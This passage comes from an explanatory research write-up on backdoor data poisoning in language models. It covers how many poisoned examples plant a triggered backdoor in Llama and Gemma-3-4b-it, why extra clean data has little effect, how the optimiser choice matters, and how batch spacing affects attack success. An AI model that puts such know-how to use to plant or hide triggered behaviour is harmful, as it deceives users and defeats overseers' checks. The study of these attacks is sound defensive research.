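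The formula may also explain why Souly and colleagues saw almost no effect from extra clean data. Pretraining text already contains a vast number of passages without the trigger, so the contrast is already complete. For every poisoned request, their Llama experiments included one harmful request without the trigger that was refused, so even the smallest datasets provided contrast. *SilentCall* also fits this account, since its clean data kept the backdoor from appearing without its trigger.

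About 50,000 poisoned lists were enough to poison Gemma-3-4b-it, a smaller model from Google, without any clean data, although according to the regression formula this should never work. The training method also matters. Gemma never learned the German backdoor when trained with plain gradient descent instead of AdamW, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight.

Extra clean data also weakened the attack eventually, with the success rate falling again once the average batch contained fewer than one poisoned example. The formula does not account for batches, so it cannot produce this decline. This suggests that at very low poison fractions, the spacing of the poisoned examples can matter as well as their number.
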